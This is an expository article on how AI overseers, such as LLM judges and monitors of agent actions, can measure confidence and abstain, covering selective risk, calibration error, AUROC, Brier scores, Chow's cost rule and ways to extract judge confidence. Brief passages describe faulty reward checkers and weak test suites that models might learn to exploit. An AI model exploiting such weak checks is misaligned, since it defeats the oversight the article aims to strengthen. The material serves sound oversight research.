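# Calibration and abstention as criteria for trustworthy AI oversight

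## Confidence, calibration and abstention in an overseer

An overseer is a person, an AI model or a team that judges what an AI system produces or does. Its verdict may be an approval, a rejection or a score. During training, the outputs that an overseer approves shape the behaviour the system learns. In an evaluation, developers add up the verdicts to compare models. In monitoring, a verdict can determine whether an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools, may send a payment or change a code base.

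An overseer can't reliably judge some of the work it reviews. A reviewer may not know the branch of mathematics that a proof uses, or may have ten minutes for a code change that takes a day to review. An AI judge may follow the first twenty steps of an argument and go wrong on the twenty-first. The overseer can still answer "approve" or "reject", and whoever reads the verdict later can't tell that it was a guess.

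An overseer abstains when it gives no verdict on a case because it is not confident enough to judge it. Confidence here is the probability the overseer assigns to its own verdict being right. A verdict is right if it agrees with the reference label, which is the answer that whoever tests the overseer takes as correct, such as an expert's ruling or the result of running the code.

Must an adequate overseer know when it cannot judge, and how could anyone check whether it does? Knowing when it cannot judge involves several properties, and an overseer can have one without the others. It can assign accurate probabilities to its verdicts overall without being able to tell which ones are wrong, or be good at telling its correct verdicts from its wrong ones even though the probabilities it assigns are far off. Statisticians have a separate measure for each property.

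### Verdicts with the right to decline

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces the theory of judges that may abstain, now applied to AI systems, to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Chow worked out the best policy for a classifier when the statistics of the problem are fully known. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied what a classifier can achieve when learning from only a finite sample, and their definitions have become standard.

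A selective classifier is a pair of functions. The verdict function f gives a verdict f(x) on a case x. The selection function g gives 1 if the classifier answers and 0 if it declines. Let y be the reference label, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Then

coverage: φ = E[ g(x) ]

selective risk: R = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x) ] / φ

where E is the average over the cases that the overseer will meet. On a labelled test set both reduce to counting. Coverage is the share of cases that get a verdict, and one minus coverage is the abstention rate. Selective risk is the number of wrong verdicts divided by the number of verdicts given, so a case on which the overseer abstains drops out of the top and the bottom of the fraction alike. The loss need not be all or nothing. *SelectiveNet* (2019) applies the same framework to regression, where the output is a number, and an overseer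 that marks answers out of ten therefore fits it too.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) builds g from a confidence function and a threshold. The classifier answers when its confidence on a case is at or above the threshold and outputs "don't know" otherwise. The confidence doesn't have to be a probability, but it should rank cases by how likely the classifier is to get them right.

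*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adapts Geifman and El-Yaniv's scheme for image classifiers to AI judges, using human preference as the reference label. Its starting problem is comparing a million pairs of model outputs, too many for people to read. An AI judge picks the better output in each pair, a second function estimates how likely human annotators are to agree with the pick, and the judge abstains when that estimate falls below a threshold.

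A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. A judge gives 1,000 verdicts at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 560 | 40 | 93.3% |
| 0.75 | 250 | 180 | 70 | 72.0% |
| 0.55 | 150 | 80 | 70 | 53.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 820 | 180 | 82.0% |

With no threshold, the judge gives a verdict on every case and is wrong 18% of the time. A threshold of 0.7 removes the lowest-confidence group, which reduces coverage to 85%. Of the remaining 850 verdicts, 110 are wrong, a selective risk of 12.9%. A threshold of 0.9 leaves only the highest-confidence group, with 60% coverage and a selective risk of 6.7% (40 in 600). The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold, so it shows all the trade-offs between the two that are available with that judge.

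At a threshold of 0.9, the judge achieves the lower risk by withholding 400 verdicts, of which 140 would have been wrong and 260 right. Whether this reduction justifies losing the 260 correct verdicts depends on how harmful a wrong verdict is compared with an abstention, which the table doesn't include.

Low selective risk is not enough by itself, because any classifier can reach zero risk by rejecting every case, as El-Yaniv and Wiener point out. They also analysed whether a classifier can never err and still answer a guaranteed share of cases, in a setting without noise where some rule in a known family labels everything correctly. The best strategy in that setting is to answer only when every rule that fits the training data gives the same verdict. If the family of rules is finite, the share of declined cases shrinks as the training sample grows. If it is infinite, there may be no guarantee.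 For classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line or flat plane, they constructed a distribution of cases on which a classifier that must never err has to reject everything. Requiring an overseer to make no errors can therefore force it to abstain on every case.

The choice of confidence function matters a great deal, even when the verdicts stay the same. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv tested two confidence functions on a trained image classifier, using ImageNet photographs. The first was the network's highest class score. The second measured how much the network's answers varied when it was run repeatedly with random parts switched off. At 60% coverage, the class score left an error rate of 10%, and the variation measure left more than 20%. The classifier was equally accurate in both cases before any answers were withheld, but the class score was better at identifying which ones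 to withhold.

### Accuracy, calibration and error ranking

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right (82% in the example), is the figure that developers publish. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) read the public reports of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of benchmark results in each report but no measure of calibration in any. Their selection was illustrative, and the earlier GPT-4 report did include a measure of calibration. But someone who chooses one of these nine models as a judge can learn from its documentation only how often it is right, not how far to trust its confidence.

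Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition, under which a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p, the answers it gives with confidence p are right with probability p. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The paper also shows that a more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. On the same image task, a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the small network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

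The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues credit to work by Naeini and others from 2015. It sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · | acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ) |

Here Bₘ is the set of verdicts in bin m, and n is the total number of verdicts. In the example, each confidence level is a natural bin. The gaps are 0.017, 0.03 and 0.017, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.017 + 0.25 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.017 = 0.02. The judge is overconfident at every level, but by so little that few users would notice.

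Suppose a second judge has the same 820 right verdicts and 180 wrong ones, but always gives its confidence as 0.82. All its verdicts fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. By this measure it is better than the judge with three levels of confidence. Yet its confidence cannot be used to choose the cases on which to abstain, because any threshold up to 0.82 accepts all 1,000 verdicts at 18% risk and any higher threshold rejects them all. Accepting 60% of the verdicts at random would leave the expected risk at 18%, compared with 6.7% for the three-level judge at the same coverage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same observation about a model that always gives its confidence as 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of the whole set of answers, so even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence need not distinguish one answer from another.

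ECE's second weakness is that it depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a judge gives 500 verdicts with 0.9 confidence and 500 with 0.7, and is right on 400 in each group. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.1. With one bin for both, overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other, and the ECE is zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that studies rarely justify their choice of bins, so an ECE reported without its binning is hard to interpret.

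What the constant judge lacks is error ranking, the ability to give higher confidence to right verdicts than to wrong ones. The measure for it is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The name comes from signal detection, but the quantity has a plain meaning. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982), a radiology paper, explained it as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen patient without it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) turns this into a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. With half credit for ties, the formula is

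AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ · P(c⁺ = c⁻)

where c⁺ is the confidence of a random right verdict and c⁻ that of a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every right verdict outranks every wrong one.

The three-level judge's 820 right and 180 wrong verdicts form 147,600 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 91,000 pairs, the two tie in 40,600, and the wrong verdict has the higher confidence in 16,000. Counting each tie as half gives 111,300/147,600, an AUROC of 0.754. The constant judge ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

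Real judges show the same split. Jung and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo, a leading model of its time, judge pairs of chatbot answers. They measured its confidence in two ways, as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer and as a number it produced when prompted. The verdicts were right 72.4% of the time in both cases, and the ECE was similarly poor, at 0.217 and 0.215. But the AUROC was 0.642 for the assigned probability and 0.550 for the stated number, which is barely above chance. Only the assigned probability was of much use for deciding when to abstain, a difference that accuracy and ECE alone would not have revealed.

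### One number for both: the Brier score

The oldest of these measures takes in calibration and ranking together. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for rain forecasts. In the form now common for verdicts that are either right or wrong, it is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

with cᵢ the confidence of verdict i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if that verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

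Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. The Brier score has this property, so it is called a proper scoring rule. An overseer that believes its verdict has a 0.7 probability of being right gets the best expected score by saying 0.7. Brier also saw the problem of a judge that gives the same probability every time. In his example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best by always saying 0.3, and scores 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19. Brier wrote that agreement between forecast and observed frequencies was not enough to show how useful forecasts were, and that the most useful ones were generally close to 0 or 1.

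The three-level judge has a Brier score of 0.1255 and the constant judge has one of 0.1476. Lower is better, so the three-level judge now ranks first, as it should. The score equals a baseline set by overall accuracy (0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476), minus a term for separating cases with different chances of success, plus a term for miscalibration. These terms are 0.0225 and 0.0004 for the three-level judge, and both are zero for the constant judge.

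A judge that assigns a probability of 0.5 to every case gets a Brier score of 0.25, whatever the truth is. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked AI judges for the probability that an answer was correct, in eight domains from arithmetic to summarisation. Eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters averaged 0.414, and four others with 7 to 9 billion averaged 0.299. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, scored 0.232. The small judges' raw probabilities were therefore worse than a constant 0.5, and the strong judge's were only slightly better. The test had just 40 items per domain and a single strong judge, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

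A Brier score has its own drawback for someone setting a threshold, because two judges can get the same score when one ranks cases well but is poorly calibrated and the other has the opposite problem. The two problems have different remedies, so in oversight it is worth reporting ECE and AUROC alongside the Brier score.

### What rescaling changes and what it leaves alone

Suppose the three-level judge's stated confidence changes from c to 0.8 + 0.2c for every verdict. Its levels of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 become 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91, but the verdicts and their ranking by confidence stay the same.

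| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Coverage at threshold 0.9 | Selective risk at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 82% | 0.020 | 0.1255 | 0.754 | 60% | 6.7% |
| Constant 0.82 | 82% | 0 | 0.1476 | 0.500 | 0% | no verdicts |
| Three levels, inflated | 82% | 0.148 | 0.1615 | 0.754 | 100% | 18.0% |

The AUROC does not change. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds for every strictly increasing rescaling, because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the confidences, including ties, which such a rescaling preserves. Calibration, however, becomes much worse. The ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.148, and the Brier score is now worse than that of the constant judge, which cannot tell any two cases apart. For a user who accepts verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or above, the error rate rises from 6.7% to 18%, because all 1,000 verdicts now pass the threshold.

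A threshold of 0.98 on the inflated scale still selects the same 600 verdicts, with the same 40 errors, so the judge has lost no information. A user with labelled cases can find that threshold by counting errors. A user without them has to take the judge's stated confidence at face value, which is safe only if the judge is calibrated.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a selective classifier with an ideal one that has the same accuracy but accepts all its right answers before any wrong one. An ideal ranking of the 1,000 verdicts would give 82% coverage with no errors. At 85% coverage it would accept 30 wrong verdicts, a risk of 3.5%, compared with 12.9% for the three-level judge. Recalibrating the judge's confidence with an order-preserving map cannot close any of this gap, because the same verdicts are accepted at a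 given coverage.

Their experiments on image classifiers support this. Temperature scaling, the most common method of recalibration, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before they become probabilities. It consistently improved ECE but left the distance from the ideal ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the cases, reduced that distance the most. With three or more possible verdicts, temperature scaling can also reorder some cases, and other researchers have measured slight gains from this. A judge that only approves or rejects gets no such gain, because its confidence depends on the difference between two scores, and dividing by a constant keeps those differences in order.

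Recalibration can make an overseer's decisions worse. Afrin and Shihab fixed a rule in advance: accept an answer if the judge gives it a probability of at least 0.5, and otherwise abstain at a loss of 0.5. They then adjusted the judges' scores with a curve that was fitted on other domains and never reverses the order of two scores. Many scores fell below 0.5, so coverage dropped from 74% to 37%, and the expected loss per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728. The threshold therefore has to change when the scale of the scores changes.

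A better ranking needs better information about which verdicts are wrong, and a high AUROC does not show what information the ranking rests on. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a confidence function tracks what the model itself knows or only recognises questions that are hard for most models. It compared versions of a model saved at different points in training, using questions that one version answered correctly and another did not. A question's difficulty is the same for both versions, so it cannot explain why only one answered correctly.

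One study measured an 8-billion-parameter model's confidence on *Jeopardy!* quiz questions by the probability it gave to its own answer. Over all questions, this measure had an AUROC of 0.886, almost the same as the 0.890 for a confidence function trained on the same versions of the model that were tested. On the questions where the versions differed, it dropped to 0.760, against 0.825 for the trained function. Recognising hard questions may be enough for an overseer that stays the same and keeps seeing the same sort of case. After an update, a ranking based on what the overseer used to find difficult can lead it to abstain on cases it has since learned to judge, and to rule on others it can no longer judge.

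## Deciding whether an overseer must be able to abstain

Many overseers have no way to abstain. A test suite passes a program or fails it, and an AI judge asked which of two answers is better has to pick one. Adding the option takes work, since it requires obtaining a confidence for each verdict, choosing a threshold and arranging another way to handle the cases below it. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do and how else the case could be handled.

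### The case for requiring abstention

When an overseer has to guess, its label looks like any other. Of the 1,000 verdicts in the earlier example, 180 are wrong. A reviewer with time to recheck 400 verdicts will find about 72 errors by picking at random, and 140 by picking the 400 with confidence below 0.9. If the judge recorded only approvals and rejections, the reviewer has to pick at random. By the time of the recheck, the labels may already be in a training set, where guesses count as much as sound verdicts.

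Forced answers also lose information when the judge is competent but the item has no single right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared asking raters for one option with asking them for every option they find reasonable. A rater who thinks a comment could fairly count as toxic or not must still choose under the first scheme, and the resulting "yes" looks the same as a confident one. Adding a "Maybe" option to yes/no questions restores the lost information. The paper also tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The usual method, which picks the judge that agrees best with forced-choice human labels, selected one that performed 34% worse than the judge selected by a method that allows for several reasonable answers. An overseer needs separate labels for "Maybe" and "I don't know", because an expert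 can help with a case that the judge doesn't understand but not with one that has two defensible answers.

Abstention matters most when the judge can't follow the work. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this setup with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They point out that on some questions the best arguments on both sides may be too complex for the judge, and the debate ends in stalemate. They hope that asking judges how uncertain they are will let oversight "fail gracefully", so that a judge who doesn't find the truth at least won't confidently believe the wrong answer. Without a stated uncertainty, a stalemate is recorded as a win for one side. This approach depends on judges being calibrated, however, and the judges in the study were still overconfident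 when they felt most sure.

### Inaction and other fallbacks

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) consider an AI aligned if it recognises what it does not know and chooses actions that work however the uncertainty turns out. The system therefore needs a safe option as well as an awareness of its limits, and they believe inaction is usually such an option. A system facing a possibly catastrophic decision can delay and gather more data. If people disagree about a question, the system can hand it back for further deliberation or choose an action that is reasonable on either view. Doing nothing may not be the best choice, but it leaves people roughly where they would be without powerful AI.

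They also give the counterexample of a driver whose brakes have failed, who may not know whether to dodge left or right around an obstacle but must quickly pick one. Overseers can face the same problem. For example, waiting doesn't help a monitor that must approve or block an AI agent's response to a cyberattack if the attack continues in the meantime. The comparison with a world without powerful AI also weakens over time. Once a hospital has reorganised its work around a system, switching it off is more disruptive than never having had it.

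An overseer has options other than giving a verdict or doing nothing. Chow's 1970 paper on rejection, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), mentions rescanning or manually inspecting the patterns that a machine declines to identify. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) puts similar steps in order for an AI judge, which searches the web for evidence when it is uncertain about an answer and flags the case for human review only if it is still uncertain afterwards.

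If nobody can judge the case, the fallback depends on what the overseer is used for. A developer can leave the example out of training or report an evaluation item as unscored, and an operator can hold an action without stopping everything else. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when not to act, counts an agent as abstaining when it blocks the problematic step of a task and completes the safe ones. Whoever deploys the overseer has to choose the fallback in advance, because abstaining has the same effect as approving if actions go ahead whenever the monitor gives no verdict.

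### Objections

An overseer with a low enough error rate on every case doesn't need to abstain. Some automatic checkers come close to this for one kind of error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty training rewards, cites a rule-based mathematics checker that accepted no wrong answers in a test but rejected 10.4% of the right ones, so only its rejections deserved a second look. But an average error rate can't establish that the rate is low on every case. An overseer may also have a low error rate on the question it answers but not on the question its user cares about. The proof checker Lean, for example, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended problem, and that person may need to abstain.

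Abstention can also be useless. If the next judge is no better and the fallback is no more tolerable than an error, passing the case on only adds work. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) examines cascades, in which one model passes some cases to a second model that uses more compute. When some cases have essentially random labels, the first model has low confidence on them and passes them on, but the second model is at chance too. If the second model is a specialist, it may be excellent on its own subject but worse than the first model elsewhere, so the first model's low confidence is a poor reason to consult it. These results are evidence against careless escalation, but not against leaving a doubtful example out of training, which doesn't require a better judge.

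The hardest objection to letting overseers abstain is that good work may go unused because nobody can judge it. Suppose an AI system designs a chip that no engineer can follow. If every overseer abstains, the company may never use the design, however good it is. Forcing a verdict would not help, because a guess adds no evidence about whether the chip works. The company could still build the chip if the possible gain justified the risk, as it sometimes will, but its managers would then be choosing to run an unverified design, and the record would show that.

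Finally, a judge may be able to abstain but rarely do so. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that AI judges under-use the non-committal verdicts that their instructions allow, such as a verdict that the evidence conflicts. It therefore uses a separate controller to decide whether to release the judges' verdict. This lets an oversight system abstain even if the model giving the verdicts cannot.

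### Chow's rule

The arguments on both sides come down to a comparison of costs. Suppose that a right verdict costs nothing, a wrong one costs L, and escalating a case to an expert costs c. An overseer with confidence p expects to lose (1 − p)L by judging. If the expert is always right, escalating costs just c, so the overseer should judge only when

(1 − p) · L < c, which means p > 1 − c/L

This is Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states it with the cost of an error set to 1, so a classifier declines when its highest probability is at most 1 − c. Chow stated that no other rule rejects fewer cases at the same error rate. If the probabilities are correct, the rule also keeps selective risk from exceeding c/L, because each verdict the overseer gives has at most a c/L chance of being wrong.

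Real experts make mistakes. If the expert errs at rate e, escalation brings an expected loss of eL on top of its price, and the condition becomes

(1 − p) · L < c + e · L, which means p > 1 − c/L − e

Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the same comparison for cascades, where the first model should pass a case to the second when the second's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of the call. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) still presents this version under Chow's name.

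If a wrong verdict carries a loss of 100 and an escalation a loss of 2, the confidence threshold for keeping a verdict is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 with a perfect expert and 0.93 with an expert who is wrong 5% of the time. The judge in the example never reports confidence above 0.95, so it escalates all 1,000 cases at the 0.98 threshold. At 0.93, it keeps the 600 verdicts in its most confident group, 40 of which are wrong, and escalates the other 400.

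| Policy | Cases escalated | Total cost, perfect expert | Total cost, expert wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every case | 0 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Threshold 0.93 | 400 | 4,800 | 6,800 |
| Threshold 0.98 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |

Each threshold gives the lowest loss for the expert it assumes. With the fallible expert, the lower threshold reduces the loss by only 200, because the judge's most confident group is right 93.3% of the time, barely above that threshold. But the lower threshold also requires 600 fewer expert reviews, which matters if experts are scarce.

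Escalating more verdicts brings diminishing returns. Sending the 150 least confident verdicts to a perfect expert removes 70 errors, nearly one for every two reviews. The next 250 reviews remove another 70, and the last 600 remove only 40, or one in fifteen. Chow showed that the optimal rule never has increasing returns, so rejection is most effective at the start, and removing the last errors requires rejecting many more cases.

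All this assumes that the judge's reported confidence is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which uses remote-sensing images from several sensors, shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors. For example, the inflated judge from earlier reports 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91 for the same three groups. At a threshold of 0.93, it keeps 850 verdicts, 110 of them wrong, and the total cost with the fallible expert rises from 6,800 to 12,050. However, confidence doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability falls. With a threshold of 0.8, a judge can confuse 0.88 with 0.96 and still decide correctly.

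The same arithmetic applies to the driver without brakes. With only two possible verdicts, the likelier one has at least an even chance of being right, so the expected loss from guessing is at most L/2, where L is the loss from a wrong verdict. If the expected loss from abstaining is greater than L/2, the overseer should always answer. For the driver, failing to swerve is about as bad as swerving the wrong way, so guessing is clearly better.

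### Training labels, evaluation scores and live actions

The costs differ between the main uses of an overseer. When it labels training data, abstaining usually costs one example. The harm from a wrong label depends on the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which a checker rewards the answers it accepts. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers it accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers it rejects. If the errors are random, they scale the learning signal by

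J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A judge that flips a coin accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones, so J is zero. Its verdicts add only noise, so a developer loses nothing by dropping those cases.

Some models can tolerate a lot of such noise. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the review covers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed.

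An overseer judging problems that are too hard for it is unlikely to err at random. One checker in the review, working without reference answers, rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. Training on its verdicts would penalise a model for solving hard problems. Abstaining on those problems would avoid the penalty but give the model nothing to learn from on them, so a developer who wants the model to improve there also needs a better checker.

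Even consistent errors in the reward can distort a model's training score more than they harm the model itself. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 tasks, once with about three tests per task deciding the reward and once with about a hundred different ones. An audit of 2,821 programs that the smaller test set rewarded but the larger one rejected found that nearly half were truly faulty. Yet the smaller set inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, while the two versions of the model finished only 0.2 points apart on new tasks. The runs were short and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models might learn to exploit the weaker tests.

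In an evaluation, the developer needs an accurate overall score, and abstentions make it harder to determine. Suppose that a judge gives verdicts on 600 of 1,000 outputs and approves 420. The pass rate among judged outputs is 70%, but those outputs are probably the easier cases. Even if every verdict is right, the pass rate over all 1,000 outputs could be anywhere from 42% to 82%. People can narrow that range by grading a sample of the other 400. A developer who wants only the overall score can instead let the judge score everything, have people label a random sample, and use those labels to estimate and correct the judge's bias. Guerdan and colleagues caution that this correction is no better than the human labels, which often come from forced choices too.

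The consequences of an overseer's mistakes are most unequal when it reviews live actions. Suppose a monitor reviews payments, and wrongly approving one costs 100, wrongly blocking one costs 5, and asking a reliable person costs 2. The monitor should approve only when it is more than 98% sure that the payment is good, but can block when it is more than 60% sure that it is bad. Otherwise it should ask. A single threshold for both verdicts would either let too many bad payments through or send people many cases that the monitor could have blocked. The harm from waiting for an answer also depends on how urgent the action is. A supplier's invoice can wait until morning, but the monitor may have to guess whether to allow a response to a spreading fault.

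### When the requirement holds

An overseer must be able to abstain if it will meet cases where its chance of error exceeds c/L + e, where L is the harm from a wrong verdict, c is the burden of the review actually available, and e is that review's error rate. If nobody else will judge the case, e drops out and c is the harm from losing the example, missing the score or delaying the action. If the overseer's chance of error never exceeds this threshold, a forced verdict is good enough. If it sometimes does, but every alternative is worse than the expected error, the overseer should answer and report its low confidence, so that others can treat the verdict as a guess.

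Requiring an overseer to abstain also makes sense only if some signal, from the judge or a separate controller, identifies the doubtful cases. Without one, we can only trust the overseer on a whole class of work or not use it there. The judge that always reports 0.82 gives no such signal. At the prices above, errors in its verdicts on 1,000 cases would cost 18,000, while sending every case to the fallible expert would cost 7,000.

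## Getting a usable confidence from an AI judge

Most AI judges return a verdict and perhaps a few lines of explanation, so a developer who wants a confidence has to obtain it separately. The six main methods differ in how much access to the model they require, how many times the judge has to run, and how many labelled examples they use.

| Method | Access | Runs per verdict | Labelled examples used |
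|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | Token probabilities | 1 | None |
| Stated number | Text only | 1 | None |
| Agreement across repeated samples | Text only | About 10 | None |
| Agreement across both presentation orders | Token probabilities, or text for a cruder version | 2 | None |
| Simulated annotators | Token probabilities | 5 | About 25 |
| Probe on internal activations | The model's internals | 1 | Thousands |

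Whatever the method, finding out whether the confidence is any good takes further labelled verdicts.

### Reading a confidence from a single run

A language model writes in small units called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next one. When a judge has to answer "A" or "B", the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compute it from the raw scores l_A and l_B that the model gives to the two letters:

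p(A) = exp(l_A) / (exp(l_A) + exp(l_B))

confidence = max( p(A), 1 − p(A) )

This takes no computation beyond producing the verdict, but many commercial services don't provide token probabilities. It also works better for judges that answer immediately than for judges that reason at length. By the time a reasoning judge writes the letter, its reasoning has usually determined the verdict, so the probability may be close to 1 even if the reasoning was bad. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning models that answer questions, with the gap between token probability and accuracy concentrated at high confidence.

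A developer can get a stated confidence from any model by asking the judge how sure it is, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, but the number may have little to do with whether the verdict is right. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four open judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on three collections of human preferences. In all twelve combinations, the stated number had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50, so it ranked right verdicts above wrong ones no better than chance. Token probability reached 0.66 to 0.80. Yet the stated number had the lower ECE in ten of the twelve, so a developer who chose by ECE would usually have picked the signal that is useless for deciding when to abstain.

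### Asking the judge more than once

Another approach is to run the judge ten times with random sampling and take the share of runs that agree with the majority verdict. This needs only the judge's text output, but it takes ten times as much computation and misses any mistake the judge makes every time. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) isolated questions on which a model was consistently wrong and none of its samples proposed the right answer. The share of agreeing votes could not separate these from questions the model got right, but the model's stated confidence separated them moderately well or better. Stated confidence is therefore sometimes more informative than agreement between runs.

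When a judge compares two answers, a developer can learn more by swapping them. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first (or second), and a single run can't reveal this. Badshah and colleagues run the judge in both orders and average:

p̄ = ½ · (p_fwd + p_rev)

confidence = max( p̄, 1 − p̄ )

p_fwd is the probability that the judge prefers a given answer when it comes first, and p_rev is the probability that it prefers the same answer when it comes second. If a judge always gives the first answer a probability of 0.95, p_fwd is 0.95 and p_rev is 0.05. The confidence is their average, 0.5, although each run alone looked almost certain. In all of the same twelve tests, this average had a higher AUROC than a single run's token probability, by 0.001 to 0.073. Without token probabilities, a developer can still check whether the judge picks the same answer in both orders. This cruder signal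 had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.77, much better than the judge's stated confidence, but it requires two runs instead of one.

Simulated annotators, the method that Jung and colleagues introduced in 2024, vary the prompt in a different way. The developer collects K example preferences from each of N people and runs the judge N times, each time with one person's examples in the prompt. The confidence is the average probability of the winning verdict:

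c(x) = max_y (1/N) · Σⱼ p( y | x; (x₁ⱼ, y₁ⱼ), …, (x_Kⱼ, y_Kⱼ) )

where x is the new case, y a possible verdict, and (xᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ) the i-th example from person j. If the simulated people disagree, the average falls. In the GPT-4-turbo test described earlier, which used the AlpacaEval benchmark, and with K = N = 5, ECE fell from 0.217 for token probability to 0.095, and AUROC rose from 0.642 to 0.723. Accuracy barely changed.

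Much of this gain seems to have come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating people. When Jung and colleagues kept the examples but assigned their labels at random, about 85% of the improvement in ECE remained, with ECE at 0.113 and AUROC at 0.705. Real labels helped more on a second task, judging summaries, where ECE was 0.079 with random labels and 0.039 with individual people's labels.

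Those results are now two years old, and the two-order method has since done better. Badshah and colleagues compared the two methods on judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The two-order method had the higher AUROC in all six comparisons (0.809 against 0.627 where the gap was largest) and needed two runs instead of five. They were testing their own method, and only on small judges, so a developer who already has annotations from several people should try both.

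### Training something to estimate the confidence

The remaining methods use labels to learn what a doubtful verdict looks like. A probe is a small model that uses a judge's activations, the numbers the judge computes internally while producing its output, to predict whether the verdict is right. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to minimise the Brier score, using the activations at the last token of the judge's response. They drew their training data from a collection of about 23,000 pairs of answers with known winners. They also told the judges to express any uncertainty in words before the verdict, so that the probe could use that information too.

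On the part of the collection with objectively correct answers, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had an ECE of 0.131 with stated numbers, 0.202 with the majority of ten samples and 0.025 with the probe. The probe also used about a tenth as much computation as sampling. We would expect the probe to have lower error on data like that it was fitted to, so the tests on two unfamiliar benchmarks are more informative. On JudgeBench, whose pairs are hard, the probe had the lowest ECE for all six Llama and Qwen judges. On the easier RewardBench, stated numbers had a lower ECE than the probe for all six. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, the ECE was 0.145 with the probe and 0.038 with the stated number.

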